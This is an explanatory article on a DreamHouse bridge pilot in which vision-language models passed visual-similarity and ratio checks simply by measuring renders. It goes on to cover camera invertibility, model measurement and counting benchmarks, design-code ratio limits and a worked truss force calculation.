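# Why vision-language models can pass visual-similarity checks on engineered structures without understanding their structure

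## The bridge test that turned out to measure lengths

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text, which can include program code. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are all VLMs. They can write a program that rebuilds an object in three dimensions from a picture of it. This ability matters for automated design, and researchers have begun to test it on structures that have to stand up, such as bridges and house frames.

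Such a test usually checks whether the rebuilt object resembles the one in the picture and whether it meets a set of engineering conditions. A small bridge test at Salesforce AI Research gives a reason to doubt that a model that passes both checks is capable of structural reasoning, which means working out from members, connections, supports and loads how a structure carries load and what a change would do to it. The designers abandoned the test and then described it in March 2026. They reported that VLMs passed everything in it, and that nothing in the task had required the models to think about how a bridge works.

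### A bridge as a short list of numbers

A truss is a rigid framework of straight members joined at their ends, usually in triangles. A truss bridge commonly has two trusses standing side by side, with the deck, which carries the traffic, between them. The long members along the top and bottom of each truss are its chords. Diagonals, and often verticals, connect the chords and divide the truss into panels, the repeating sections that can be counted from the side. The span is the distance between the supports, and the height, or depth, of the truss is the distance between the chords.

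In a truss bridge, weight on the deck reaches the joints of the truss, and the members carry the force to the supports in tension or compression. Engineers call this chain of members from the load to the ground the load path. An arch bridge instead carries its load along a curve and pushes outwards as well as downwards on the abutments at its ends. The rise of an arch is the height of its highest point above those ends.

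A Howe truss and a Pratt truss can have the same span, height and number of panels, and differ from the side only in which way their diagonals slope. In a Howe truss the diagonals work in compression and the verticals in tension, while in a Pratt truss it is the other way round. A plain Warren truss has no verticals, and its diagonals zigzag between the chords.

Because a truss's panels repeat, a program can build the whole truss from a short list of numbers, called a parametric description. For example, *Bridge generator algorithm*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), generates truss bridges in glulam (timber glued together in layers) from architectural parameters, structural demands and production constraints. Its premise is that efficient bridges of this type will largely be standardized.

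In a made-up example, the list gives a span of 60 metres, a height of 7.5 metres and eight panels. The program divides 60 by 8 and places nine joints along the bottom, 7.5 metres apart. It copies those joints 7.5 metres higher up, connects neighbours along both rows to make the chords, and then adds a vertical at each pair of joints and a diagonal in each panel. That makes 8 + 8 + 9 + 8 = 33 members for a box-shaped truss, and 66 for the pair. The programmer, not whoever supplied the three numbers, had already decided which members meet.

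Another program can compute an image, called a render, from the finished 3D model, using a camera with a known position and lens.

### Two kinds of check

A visual-similarity check compares a render of the model's output with the target image. The simplest measure is pixel error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, which is zero for identical images. Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each image into a long vector, then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Two common networks for this are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to place images near their matching captions, and DINO, which Meta trained on images alone.

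Researchers who have both 3D models can compare the shapes directly instead of comparing images. Volume overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), divides the volume the two objects share by the volume that at least one of them fills, so a perfect match scores 1. To compute Chamfer distance, researchers sample points from both surfaces, measure the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface, and average those distances in both directions.

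None of these four measures takes loads, supports or materials as an input. A truss with a thin gap at one joint, where a diagonal stops just short of the chord, would score almost as well on all of them as the same truss without the gap.

A structural check tests whether the described object meets stated engineering conditions, regardless of its appearance. Some checks compare two dimensions, such as whether the ratio of span to height lies in a permitted range. Others trace contacts from member to member to confirm that each one is connected to the ground. A fuller check applies loads, calculates the force in every member and compares it with what that member can bear. Saying that a model "passed the structural tests" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of check was used.

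### What happened in the pilot

*DreamHouse*, by Yang, Dai and colleagues, presents a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) about timber-framed houses. Their earlier idea was to use bridges, as they describe in an appendix. Bridges seemed suitable because published design codes define what is acceptable, the geometry is unambiguous, and the renders show a lot of detail.

The model received one reference render and had to produce a structurally valid truss or arch bridge to match. It filled in a record called BridgeParams, a Python "dataclass" (a form with named fields), rather than writing out joints and members. The researchers then ran 26 validation tests on the record and rendered the resulting bridge to compare it with the original.

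According to Yang and colleagues, six numbers in the record determine the geometry:

- `span_length`, the distance the bridge crosses
- `truss_height`
- `num_panels`, a whole number
- `deck_width`
- `chord_width`, the thickness of the main members
- `arch_rise`

The appendix lists the field names without defining them, so the meanings given here follow ordinary usage. The record probably also held other information. The appendix shows four sample bridges: a glulam Howe truss, a steel Pratt truss, a steel Warren truss and a steel arch. Six dimensions don't specify whether a bridge is steel or timber, or which way its diagonals lean, so that information must have come from other fields or from outside the record. Either way, the model would have been choosing a predefined pattern rather than laying one out itself.

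The 26 tests drew on three American design codes: the state highway officials' association's bridge specifications (AASHTO LRFD), the steel institute's AISC 360 and the concrete institute's ACI 318. The last two are, by title, building codes. The appendix describes only three of the tests. Test 1 concerns the ratio of span to depth, Test 6 the proportions of a panel and Test 7 the rise of the arch. Each checks only whether a ratio falls between two fixed limits, without calculating traffic loads or member strengths.

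The models recovered a near-perfect BridgeParams record from a single image on the first attempt. Their outputs passed every test, and the renders were visually indistinguishable from the originals.

That is a bad result for a benchmark meant to separate strong models from weak ones, and the researchers traced it to their own set-up. The camera always stood at a distance proportional to the span and pointed at the middle of the bridge, so a viewer could measure or count each of the six numbers in the picture. The tests then narrowed the possible answers further. According to the appendix, a model could satisfy them if it could "read two distances from an image and solve a pair of inequalities". The benchmark had become what Yang and colleagues call a "visual measurement task", which required no reasoning about how members connect, where the load goes or in what order a builder would assemble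 the pieces.

Test designers call this a shortcut, meaning a way to pass without using the ability the test is meant to measure. The shortcut was fair, because the instructions asked for a valid bridge that matched the picture, and careful measuring produces one as long as the pictured bridge is itself valid.

The team switched from bridges to timber-framed houses, arguing that the structurally important quantities in these houses lie inside the frame, where they cannot be seen from outside.

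### What the appendix leaves out

The pilot takes up about a page and a half and has no table of results. Yang and colleagues do not say how many bridges they tried, and they identify the models only as "frontier VLMs". The main experiments in the same paper used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the pilot may well have used some of these, but that is a guess. They write "near-perfect" without giving an error figure for any of the six parameters, and "visually indistinguishable" without giving a similarity score or saying whether a person or a program made the comparison. They also report no pass rate and describe only three of the 26 tests.

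The missing bridge prompt may be the most important gap. The timber-frame prompts include several facts about the target, such as the exact width and depth of the lot, with instructions to copy them. If the bridge prompt similarly supplied the span, or listed the permitted ranges, the model had less to read from the image than the story suggests.

These gaps weaken some parts of the account more than others. The researchers built the set-up they describe (six numbers, a camera tied to the span, tests on simple ratios), and anyone can work out by hand what follows from it. Readers have to take the models' reported performance on trust. In the appendix, the researchers argue that the task could be solved by measuring, but they give no evidence about what went on inside the models, so they don't show that the models solved it that way.

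Nobody outside the team seems able to settle these points by rerunning the pilot. In May 2026 the DreamHouse project page had "Code" and "Demo" links, but its text covered only timber frames. The home page of the first author, Luyu Yang, listed no bridge code or data, but it didn't list DreamHouse either, so that omission is weak evidence. Searches for BridgeParams and the render script, `bridge_render.py`, found no public release.

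Models have also improved in ways that make the reported result easier to believe. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* asks AI agents to draw floor plans of apartments from about twenty interior photographs each. On a scale where random answers score 0 and a perfect plan scores 1, Gemini 4 Carbon ties the human score of 0.586. Gemini 3 Flash, from the DreamHouse experiments, ranks 30th of the 34 models listed. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, the architect Stephen Gallagher (2026) tested thirteen models and found that technical drawing, still crude in the spring of 2026, had improved dramatically by the autumn. Neither test covers loads, but both require getting layout and proportion right. A regular truss in a clean render is easier to measure than a flat shown in twenty snapshots, so a shortcut that worked for the VLMs of early 2026 probably works better for current ones.

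### Bridges without a picture to copy

*PolyBridgeBench* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites DreamHouse, returns to bridges with a different task. It gives the model a picture of an empty crossing and data on the terrain, materials, vehicles and budget, but no finished bridge to match. The model has to list every joint and member itself, which the BridgeParams record did not let it do. A program first checks explicit rules, such as whether any member is too long, any joint is isolated or the design costs too much. A design that passes goes into the physics engine of the game Poly Bridge, where all the vehicles must get across.

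The two stages gave very different scores for some models. Zhao and colleagues ran six VLMs on 189 levels, with three attempts at each. With a generous budget, Qwen3-VL-Plus produced at least one rule-abiding bridge on 92.1% of levels, but a working bridge on only 12.2%. The gap was far smaller for Claude Sonnet 5, at 97.9% and 81.5%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest share of levels with a working bridge under the generous budget, at 84.7%, but fell to 24.9% under the tight one. Claude Sonnet 5 came first under the tight budget, with 50.8%.

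These figures cannot replace those missing from the pilot, because the rules are different, the bridges are flat, and a game's physics is not a design code. They do show that a VLM can satisfy a list of explicit rules about a bridge, level after level, and still mostly produce bridges that fail under traffic. The Salesforce pilot, as far as the appendix shows, never ran traffic across a bridge, and it gave the models a finished bridge to measure.

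## When one image fixes the parameters

Whether a viewer can solve the bridge task by measuring depends first on the render, regardless of which model is used. A rendering program takes a list of parameters and returns an image. The render is invertible (in mathematical terms, injective or one-to-one) if different lists always give different images. Each image then comes from exactly one list, and a viewer who knows the program and the camera can in principle recover that list.

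Some renders are invertible only up to size. Two parameter lists then give the same image exactly when multiplying every length in one by the same factor gives the other. The viewer can recover the object's proportions but not its dimensions in metres. A many-to-one render loses more than size, because some objects that differ in shape or construction give the same image. For instance, a solid box and a hollow box with the same outer dimensions look alike from every side.

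These definitions suit an image with unlimited detail. A real image is a grid of pixels, so two bridges whose heights differ by a millimetre can produce the same file. In practice, a viewer can calculate the parameters from an invertible render only to within some error, which depends on how many pixels each part covers.

Yang and colleagues describe the parameters of their bridge render as "analytically invertible", meaning that they can be calculated from the image. Their description of the camera implies something slightly weaker, that the image determines the parameters only up to the bridge's overall size.

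### How the span in metres cancels out

A pinhole camera is the standard simple model of a camera. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole, so an object's size in the picture is proportional to its real size divided by its distance.

Put the origin at the middle of the bridge, with x running along the span, y upwards and z across the deck towards the camera. The camera faces the bridge square-on from a distance d. A point at (x, y, z) then appears in the picture at

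u = f · x / (d − z) and v = f · y / (d − z),

where f is the focal length in pixels. In the pilot the camera stood at d = c · L, where L is the span and c is a constant. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by L gives

u = f · (x/L) / (c − z/L) and v = f · (y/L) / (c − z/L).

Every position in the picture now depends on fractions of the span, not on its length in metres. The generator sets those fractions from height/span, deck width/span, chord width/span, rise/span and the number of panels. With eight panels, for example, the joints along the bottom chord are one eighth of the span apart.

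The appendix does not give the value of c or the camera angle, so a worked example has to supply its own. The made-up bridge spans 60 metres, is 7.5 metres high and has eight panels. Here its deck is 9 metres wide, its chords are 0.4 metres thick, c is 1.5 and f is 1,140 pixels. The camera stands 90 metres from the middle of the bridge, and a 60-metre line through that middle covers 1,140 / 1.5 = 760 pixels. The near truss is 4.5 metres closer, so it covers 1,140 × 60 / 85.5 = 800 pixels.

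Doubling every length makes the span 120 metres, moves the camera back to 180 metres, and puts the near truss 171 metres from the camera. The truss still covers 1,140 × 120 / 171 = 800 pixels. Every other part of the bridge also stays the same size in the image, so the two images are identical.

Overall scale is the only information about the parameters that the image loses, as taking logarithms of the lengths shows. The image depends on the panel count and on the ratios of height, deck width, chord width and rise to span. In logarithms, these ratios become four differences, such as ln(height) − ln(span). Multiplying every length by k adds ln k to all five logarithms, which leaves the differences and the panel count unchanged. Any other change to the lengths alters at least one difference. Of the five independent directions in which the logarithms can vary, the image therefore loses only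 (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is uniform scaling. (A truss without an arch has no rise, so it has one fewer length.) This assumes a view in which each of the four ratios has a visible effect.

### How precisely a viewer can read the ratios

The span and height of the near truss are the same distance from the camera, so the ratio of their pixel lengths equals the ratio of their real lengths, and a viewer doesn't need to know c or f to find it. A span of 800 pixels and a height of 100 give a ratio of 8, and a one-pixel error in the height changes it only to 7.92 or 8.08.

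The panel count is even less prone to error because it must be a whole number. If a viewer measures one panel as 95 pixels wide instead of 100, dividing 800 by 95 gives 8.4, which rounds to the correct 8. Thin parts are much harder to measure accurately. The table shows how a one-pixel error affects each dimension of the example bridge, for a viewer who already knows that the span is 60 metres. The arch is a separate made-up bridge with the same span.

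| Dimension | True size | Size in the picture | Reading with a one-pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch rise | 15 m | 200 px | 14.9 to 15.1 m |
| Truss height | 7.5 m | 100 px | 7.4 to 7.6 m |
| Deck width, from 12° above | 9 m | about 25 px | 8.6 to 9.4 m |
| Chord width | 0.4 m | about 5 px | 0.33 to 0.48 m |

Of these dimensions, chord width matters most for strength because it helps determine how much force a member can bear. It is also the hardest to measure accurately from the picture. A "near-perfect" chord width would have required a large image, a lucky guess or information from outside the picture.

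### Where a correct span in metres could have come from

The `span_length` field presumably held a length in metres or feet. If the models filled it in correctly, they cannot have calculated the length from the bridge's proportions. Yang and colleagues do not say where the value came from or whether they checked it separately from the ratios.

The simplest possibility is that the prompt supplied the scale, as the timber-frame prompts supplied the size of the lot. The picture might also have contained a detail whose real size never changes. Suppose the program drew every bridge with a railing 1.1 metres high. The railing would be 14.7 pixels tall on the 60-metre bridge and half that on the 120-metre bridge, so the two images would differ. But the railing would give only a rough estimate of the span. On the 60-metre bridge, a one-pixel error in its height could give any span between 56 and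 64 metres.

Typical values could also have helped. A viewer who estimates that the deck's width is 0.15 of the span, and knows that a two-lane road bridge is often about 9 metres wide, can guess a span of 60 metres. If the deck were 8 metres wide, the span would be about 53 metres, and if it were 11 metres wide, about 73. If the generator drew its spans from a short list of round numbers, a rough guess like this might often have been right.

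Some of the spans may also have been wrong. A bridge ten times too large would look the same when re-rendered, because the camera would move back in proportion. It would also pass the three ratio tests that the appendix describes, although the stress from a bridge's own weight grows with its size. The other 23 tests may include some limits in metres, which could catch the error.

The timber-frame benchmark uses the same camera rule. The camera stands at 1.05 or 1.10 times the structure's bounding diagonal, the longest line through the box that encloses it. The program calculates this distance separately for the target and for the model's house. Yang and colleagues wanted 7-metre cottages and 14-metre colonial houses to fill the frame about equally. As a side effect, a house with perfect proportions but half the correct size would lose nothing on the visual score.

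### Deck width, foreshortening and hidden members

The width of the deck is harder to see than the height of the truss because, in a side view, the width runs along the line of sight. Engineers' elevation drawings use parallel projection, in which distance has no effect on drawn size. The far truss falls exactly behind the near one, so even in this simple family of bridges, one with a 9-metre deck and one with a 12-metre deck can produce the same drawing.

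An image from a pinhole camera in the same place does contain some information about the width. In the example, the far truss is 94.5 metres away and covers 724 pixels, while the near truss covers 800. A viewer can calculate from the ratio of these pixel counts that the deck's width is one tenth of the camera's distance. To express the width as a fraction of the span, the viewer also needs to know c or the focal length.

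Raising the camera makes the deck's width easier to measure. Four of the five timber-frame views are from 12 degrees above the horizontal, and at that angle the 9-metre deck appears as a band about 25 pixels deep. Yang and colleagues list the ratio of deck width to span among the quantities a viewer could measure, so the pilot's camera was probably somewhat above the bridge or off to one side.

Moving the camera to one side causes foreshortening, which makes a length that points partly towards the camera look shorter than it is. If the camera moves 30 degrees round from the square-on position, the span shrinks in the picture to about 87% of its former length, while the height hardly changes. Dividing the span's pixel length by the height's now gives 6.9 instead of 8. Panels of equal length also look unequal, because the nearer ones appear larger. The viewer can still recover the true proportions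 by correcting for the camera angle, if they know it or can work it out.

In one timber-frame result, Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, produced a house so shallow that it was nearly flat, yet Yang and colleagues report that its silhouette still passed from the front. One of their five views is diagonal because errors in depth are ambiguous from any single side.

Members can also block one another from view. In a truss bridge, the near truss covers parts of the far one, and the deck covers the beams beneath it. This causes no ambiguity in the pilot because the generator always makes the far truss a copy of the near one, so a viewer who has measured one truss knows both. If the generator could omit a single diagonal from the far truss, and a near member covered the gap, the bridges with and without that diagonal would produce the same image. Invertibility therefore depends on both the generator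 and the camera, and a single image determines more of the structure when the generator can vary fewer things.

### Older work on measuring and rebuilding from one picture

Single-view metrology is the study of how to take measurements from a single photograph, such as a person's height from a security camera image. It relies on the regularities of perspective. Parallel lines converge in a photograph towards a vanishing point, and the vanishing points of all horizontal lines lie on the horizon. If the camera is level and the ground is flat, the horizon crosses every upright object at the height of the lens. A lamp post that the horizon cuts in half is therefore twice as tall as the lens is high, however far away it stands.

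An analyst can find many such ratios without knowing any dimension of the scene, but needs one known length to convert them into metres. The bridge pilot is an easy case for these methods because the chords are long, straight and parallel, the panels repeat, and nothing blurs the image. As with any other photograph, though, the bridge's size can't be determined without a known length.

Inverse graphics aims more broadly to recover a full description of a scene, including its materials and lighting, from which a program could redraw the picture. In *Thinking in Blender*, He, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Lawrence Roberts's 1963 thesis on how a machine could perceive solid objects. They also built a system that uses a VLM, Claude Opus 4.7, to write a program for the 3D software Blender from one picture.

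The VLM first breaks the scene into a tree of objects and parts, and builds a rough version of each part from simple solids such as cubes and cones. It does this several times and keeps the most complete attempt. It then refines the shapes, the materials, the arrangement of the objects and the lighting, in that order. In each stage, the VLM writes code and renders the result. In a separate role as verifier, it compares the render with the original picture and returns a list of corrections. The stage ends when the verifier approves the result or after a fixed number of rounds, such as five for shape and two for lighting.

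Working in stages helped. On one set of synthetic scenes, the system beat two versions of an earlier method on five of six similarity measures. Its renders were still far from exact copies. They averaged 13.58 decibels on a logarithmic measure of pixel error where higher is better, which corresponds to a typical error of about a fifth of the full brightness range. The best competing method averaged 12.33 decibels.

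The scoring was also forgiving. Where He and colleagues had the true 3D model, they fitted the reconstruction to it and then rendered both from the same camera, so that a poor guess about the camera would not count against the shape. One of their two fitting methods can bend a shape as well as move it, so the fitting may have removed some errors in the shape before the comparison.

The system had to guess at parts the picture did not show. In one photograph, a basket's contents were mostly hidden. The basket held bread sticks, but the system filled it with round loaves, which fit the visible outline equally well.

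In the bridge pilot, nearly all of the inverse-graphics work was already done, so high-quality copies are much less surprising there than in open scenes. Whether making such a copy amounts to understanding the scene is a separate question.

### How well models measure lengths

To recover the parameters from an invertible render, a model has to measure the image. *Unleashing Perception-Time Scaling to Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of this skill, which the pilot required. In its benchmark, DisTANCE, models see a few coloured circles, triangles and rectangles and estimate one length relative to another, such as the height of the image if the radius of the red circle is 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested without special training, came within 10% of the true answer on 36% of the length questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22%.

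These models' estimates were usually off by more than 10%, which for a bridge with a true ratio of 8 means an answer below 7.2 or above 8.8. Longer written reasoning hardly helped. Li and colleagues instead trained a small model to pick a reference segment in the picture and lay it end to end along the target, as a person might with a short ruler. Together with reinforcement learning, this raised the share of answers within 10%, averaged over lengths, perimeters and areas, from 8.0% to 64.7%.

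Reading a gauge requires similar precision. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), by the FlagEval team at the research institute BAAI, tested models on 2,442 pictures of instruments such as rulers, clocks and pressure gauges. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right unit for 96.2% of the real photographs but the right value for only 30.7%. GPT-5, one of the models in the main DreamHouse experiments, got the value right for 19.9%. The team also found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B relied on typical values when reading clocks, answering "10:10" for 73% of the real photographs.

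These failures can occur even when the image encoder, the part of a VLM that turns pixels into numbers, preserves the geometry. In *NoReGeo*, Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues asked more than 45 models simple questions about points and lines, such as whether two segments are parallel, and allowed no written reasoning. The best model reached about 65%. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the output of an unchanged image encoder, and it solved the tasks almost perfectly. The encoder's output contained the information, but the models were failing to use it.

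Li, Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with solid objects in *PURESPACE*. Their generator builds stepped blocks from a list of heights and corner positions, which is similar to the bridge record. Models must then choose, from four options, how a block looks when turned, how it looks from above, or which piece would complete it to a cube. On the easy version, GPT-4o scored 36%, compared with 25% for guessing and 97% for people.

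The researchers next trained a small separate network to read the parameters from the single picture. A program used those parameters to render the block from the required angle, and GPT-4o only had to pick the option that matched. Its score rose to 97%. One picture therefore contained enough information to rebuild the block, at least for a network trained on thousands of blocks from the same generator. The researchers asked for the view from above because front and side views of these blocks can be ambiguous.

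Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better at measuring. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the robotics model of that name scored 86% without any tools on Google DeepMind's own gauge-reading test, compared with 23% for its predecessor. These scores are not comparable with the FlagEval team's because the two tests use different pictures.

Even so, the older results don't fit well with a near-perfect record of reading parameters from one image in early 2026. A clean, regular truss is easier to measure than scattered triangles, which may explain part of the difference. The prompt may also have supplied some of the numbers, or the researchers may have used "near-perfect" loosely.

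### Counting panels

A viewer has to count panels as well as measure lengths, and a miscount causes a larger error than mismeasuring by one pixel. Counting nine panels instead of eight on the 60-metre bridge reduces the estimated panel length from 7.5 metres to 6.7.

The most recent evidence on counting comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. The models had no tools. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, while Gemini 3 Flash, from the DreamHouse experiments, answered 77.3% correctly. Across the 18 main models, 23% of the wrong answers came from miscounting objects. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, such as an answer off by one. Models repeatedly miscounted objects that were partly hidden or overlapping, and extra reasoning made little difference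 to counting. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the test's development, so these error rates overstate how often models miscount objects in ordinary pictures.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found that models tend to undercount, and that the share of objects they miss grows with the true number. Eight panels are therefore an easier test than thirty. With a bridge, unlike a pile of loose objects, a viewer can also check the count by dividing the span by the width of one panel.

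In the same study, models had to follow a path through an image step by step. They usually went wrong within the first move or two, and no model completed a single path exactly. Following a load path through a picture of a truss would take a similar skill, but the bridge record never required it.

### What changes when a model can run code

A VLM that can run code can measure lengths instead of judging them by eye. It can crop and enlarge the picture, find the coordinates of two points, and subtract. On the gauge test, Graesser and Xu report that zooming, pointing and calculating proportions in code raised the same robotics model's score from 86% to 93%. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of images from biology laboratories, likewise found that most models improved markedly when they could crop, zoom and measure with code.

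Running code on an image does not always help. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in audits of several tool-use benchmarks, models could solve most of the same problems without the tools. Code is more likely to help with precise measurement than with recognising what a picture shows. The bridge appendix does not mention whether the models could run code on the image.

Tools also introduce their own errors. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) describes a system in which a model counts by placing numbered marks on a picture. In a trial run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 when the program expected pixels, so every mark landed at about 0.77 times its correct distance from the corner of the image. The model repeated the same wrong points four times without detecting the error.

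That mistake would make a count wrong, but the bridge's ratio of span to height would still be 8 if every coordinate shrank by the same factor. The ratio changes when the picture is not square. Suppose the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high, and a model uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 in both directions. The span of 800 pixels comes out as 800 units, but the height of 100 pixels comes out as 200, so the ratio falls from 8 to 4.

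For a clean render seen from the side, a short script can do the measuring without a VLM. It finds the outermost pixels that differ from the background, allows for the thickness of the chords, and divides the width by the height.

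## What a ratio test asks and what it leaves out

A viewer doesn't have to measure a bridge precisely to pass the three ratio tests that Yang and colleagues describe.

| Test | Ratio | Permitted range | What passes on a 60-metre span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Span to depth | 7 to 11 | Depth of 5.5 to 8.6 m |
| 6 | Panel aspect ratio | 0.65 to 1.40 | 6 to 11 panels, if the depth is 7.5 m |
| 7 | Arch rise | 0.10 to 0.40 | Rise of 6 to 24 m |

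The appendix doesn't define the last two ratios. The table uses rise divided by span for the arch ratio, and its panel counts pass whether the aspect ratio means length over height or height over length.

These "tight algebraic constraints", as Yang and colleagues call them, rule out many possible shapes but leave a lot of room for error. If a bridge's true ratio of span to depth is 9, a viewer can misread it by 22% in either direction and still give an answer between 7 and 11. That is more than twice the 10% margin used to judge models' length estimates in the DisTANCE benchmark. The example bridge has eight panels, but any count from six to eleven would pass. There is less room for error near the edge of a range. If the true ratio is 7.2, an underestimate of 3% fails.

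### An answer that needs no picture

A solver could pass all three tests without looking at the picture. It would give every bridge a span-to-depth ratio of 9, a rise-to-span ratio of 0.25 and nine panels. Each panel would then be as long as it is high, so its aspect ratio would be 1 whichever way the test defines it.

A solver that gives the same fixed answer every time, without seeing the image, scores 100% on these three tests. Test designers call this score a blind baseline. A solver needs the image only for the visual match, where the fixed answer would usually fail. If the target were a 60-metre bridge with a depth of 8 metres and six panels, the fixed answer would be visibly too shallow and have three panels too many.

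Yang and colleagues write that a model had only to check its measurements against "publicly available code ratios", which suggests that many of the other 23 tests are similar. But the three design codes behind the suite also contain strength rules, and some of the tests may apply them. A strength test would need inputs that the six geometric numbers don't supply, such as loads, the grade of steel and the wall thickness of hollow members.

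### Why engineers use ratios

Ratios help engineers begin a design. The forces in a truss depend on its depth and weight, but engineers can't know the weight until they have chosen the depth and sized the members. They therefore start with a plausible shape and refine it. SteelConstruction.info's *Bridges* describes designers selecting the principal dimensions early and then evaluating them in more detail. *Efficient Design of Spanning Trusses Guided by Design Diagrams* (2018) reports that engineers often have to rely on intuition or rules of thumb to choose a truss's ratio of depth to span.

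Arches have similar rules. In *Preliminary Design and Parametric Study of Minimum-Weight Steel Tied-Arch Bridges*, Jorquera-Lucerga and García-Guerrero (2025) recommend a rise of between 1/7 and 1/5 of the span to keep the weight down. (In a tied arch, the deck holds the two ends together, so they don't push outwards on the abutments.) The pilot's range is far wider, so the blind solver's rise of 1/4 passes even though it is above the recommended maximum. Jorquera-Lucerga and García-Guerrero also warn that their method considers only how far the bridge sags. Designers still have to check separately whether the arch would buckle or its cross-section would fail.

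The panel test keeps the diagonals at roughly 33 to 57 degrees from the horizontal. Only the vertical part of a diagonal's force helps hold up the load, so a diagonal at 33 degrees must carry 1.8 times the load it supports, compared with 1.2 times at 57 degrees. However, steeper diagonals mean more panels and joints.

The ratio of span to depth is mainly a guide to stiffness. Wright and Walker, in *Vibration and Deflection of Steel Bridges*, give this relation for bridges built on steel girders:

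δ/L = K · σ · (L/d)

Here δ is the deflection (the distance the bridge sags), L is the span, d is the depth, σ is the stress the load causes in the girder, and K depends on how the load is spread. At the same stress, doubling the ratio of span to depth doubles the sag as a fraction of the span. But a ratio test leaves out the stress. By this formula, a bridge with a ratio of 11 sags less relative to its span than one with a ratio of 7 and twice the stress.

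*Improved Live Load Deflection Criteria for Steel Bridges* (Roeder, Barth and Bergman, 2002) traces ratio limits in American practice to the American Railway Engineering Association's specifications of 1905. The association required a truss to be at least a tenth as deep as its span, and the highway officials' association later adopted the same figure. Both still used it in 1953, although by then the highway limit for plate girders had fallen from 1/12 to 1/25. For trusses, the rule means a maximum span-to-depth ratio of 10, slightly stricter than the pilot's 11. The appendix doesn't explain the difference, but engineers have measured both span and depth in different ways over the years.

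A sound bridge can be shallow enough to fail a ratio test. From 1935 the highway rules allowed a shallower bridge if the designer used heavier sections to prevent any extra sag. *Geometric Constraints*, from the Texas Department of Transportation, tells designers to meet the span-to-depth ratios unless they need a shallower bridge to leave enough clearance below.

The evidence for the limits is also weak. Wright and Walker report that in 1958 a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers looked for the basis of the ratio limit and found no clear one. They also cite measurements on several types of bridges, including trusses, with ratios between 5 and 20. The measurements showed no systematic link between the ratio and the extra deflection caused by a vehicle's motion.

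Even calculating the sag directly misses much of what damages bridges. A common American limit allows a bridge to sag under traffic by no more than 1/800 of its span, or 75 millimetres on a 60-metre bridge. Roeder and colleagues analysed bridges damaged by deformation and traced the damage to causes this limit doesn't check for, such as uneven movement between neighbouring members and local rotation.

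### What a design code requires

In the current American highway code, AASHTO LRFD, the limits on sag are optional for most bridges, although most agencies still apply them. AISC's *Limit States* (2022), a chapter of the steel institute's bridge design handbook, sets out the requirement at the centre of the code. Every component and connection must satisfy

Σ ηγQ ≤ φR

On the left, Q is the force that a load such as traffic causes in the part. The designer multiplies it by γ, a safety factor that is larger for less predictable loads, and by η, a further adjustment, then adds up the products for all the loads acting together. On the right, R is the part's calculated resistance, and φ usually reduces it to allow for uncertainty about the material and the calculation.

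The designer checks this inequality for several kinds of failure. The strength checks use the largest loads expected in 75 years, and the main one multiplies traffic loads by 1.75. Other checks cover everyday use, cracking under repeated loads, and extreme events. The code's factors are set so that average resistance generally exceeds average load by 3.5 standard deviations of the difference between them. If that difference follows a normal distribution, the load exceeds the resistance in about one case in 4,300.

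A ratio test does not calculate either side of the inequality.

### Finding the forces in a truss

To see how an engineer would find the forces, suppose the example bridge has two Pratt trusses, each 60 metres long and 7.5 metres deep, with eight square panels. Each truss carries 50 kilonewtons (kN) per metre, or about five tonnes per metre, including its own weight.

One end of the truss rests on a hinge, which prevents it from moving vertically or lengthwise. The other rests on a roller, which lets the steel expand lengthwise in warm weather. The hinge can supply both vertical and horizontal reaction forces, and the roller only a vertical one. The total load is 3,000 kN, so each support pushes up with 1,500 kN.

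Before calculating the member forces, an engineer can check whether the truss has the right number of members. The forces at each joint must balance both horizontally and vertically, which gives two equations per joint. The unknowns are the force in each member and the reactions at the supports. If balance alone is to determine all the forces, the numbers must match:

m + r = 2j

where m is the number of members, r the number of reactions and j the number of joints. The example truss has 33 members, 3 reactions and 18 joints, and 33 + 3 = 2 × 18. With one member fewer, it could not resist every possible load. With one more, the engineer would also need to know how stiff the members are, because they could share the load in different ways.

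The count is necessary but not sufficient, so an engineer also has to check where the members are. Suppose a builder moves the diagonal from the second panel to the third, which then has two crossing diagonals. The truss still has 33 members, but nothing braces the second panel. In the idealized truss, whose members can turn freely at the joints, that panel would fold sideways like an unbraced picture frame and the bridge would collapse.

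The engineer can then work from joint to joint, starting at a support. The joint at the left-hand support receives 1,500 kN from below and carries 187.5 kN of load, because it supports half a panel. The vertical member above it must therefore carry the remaining 1,312.5 kN in compression. At the top of that member, the vertical part of the first diagonal's tension must also be 1,312.5 kN. The diagonal slopes at 45 degrees, so its full tension is 1,312.5 / sin 45°, or about 1,856 kN. The top chord balances the horizontal part with 1,312.5 kN of compression.

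Continuing towards the middle, the engineer finds that the compression in the top chord rises from panel to panel, from about 1,313 kN to 2,250, 2,813 and finally 3,000 kN. A quicker calculation confirms the last figure. At mid-span, the bending effect of a uniform load w is wL²/8, and the two chords resist it with equal and opposite forces separated by the depth h. The chord force is therefore

wL²/(8h) = 50 × 60² / (8 × 7.5) = 3,000 kN.

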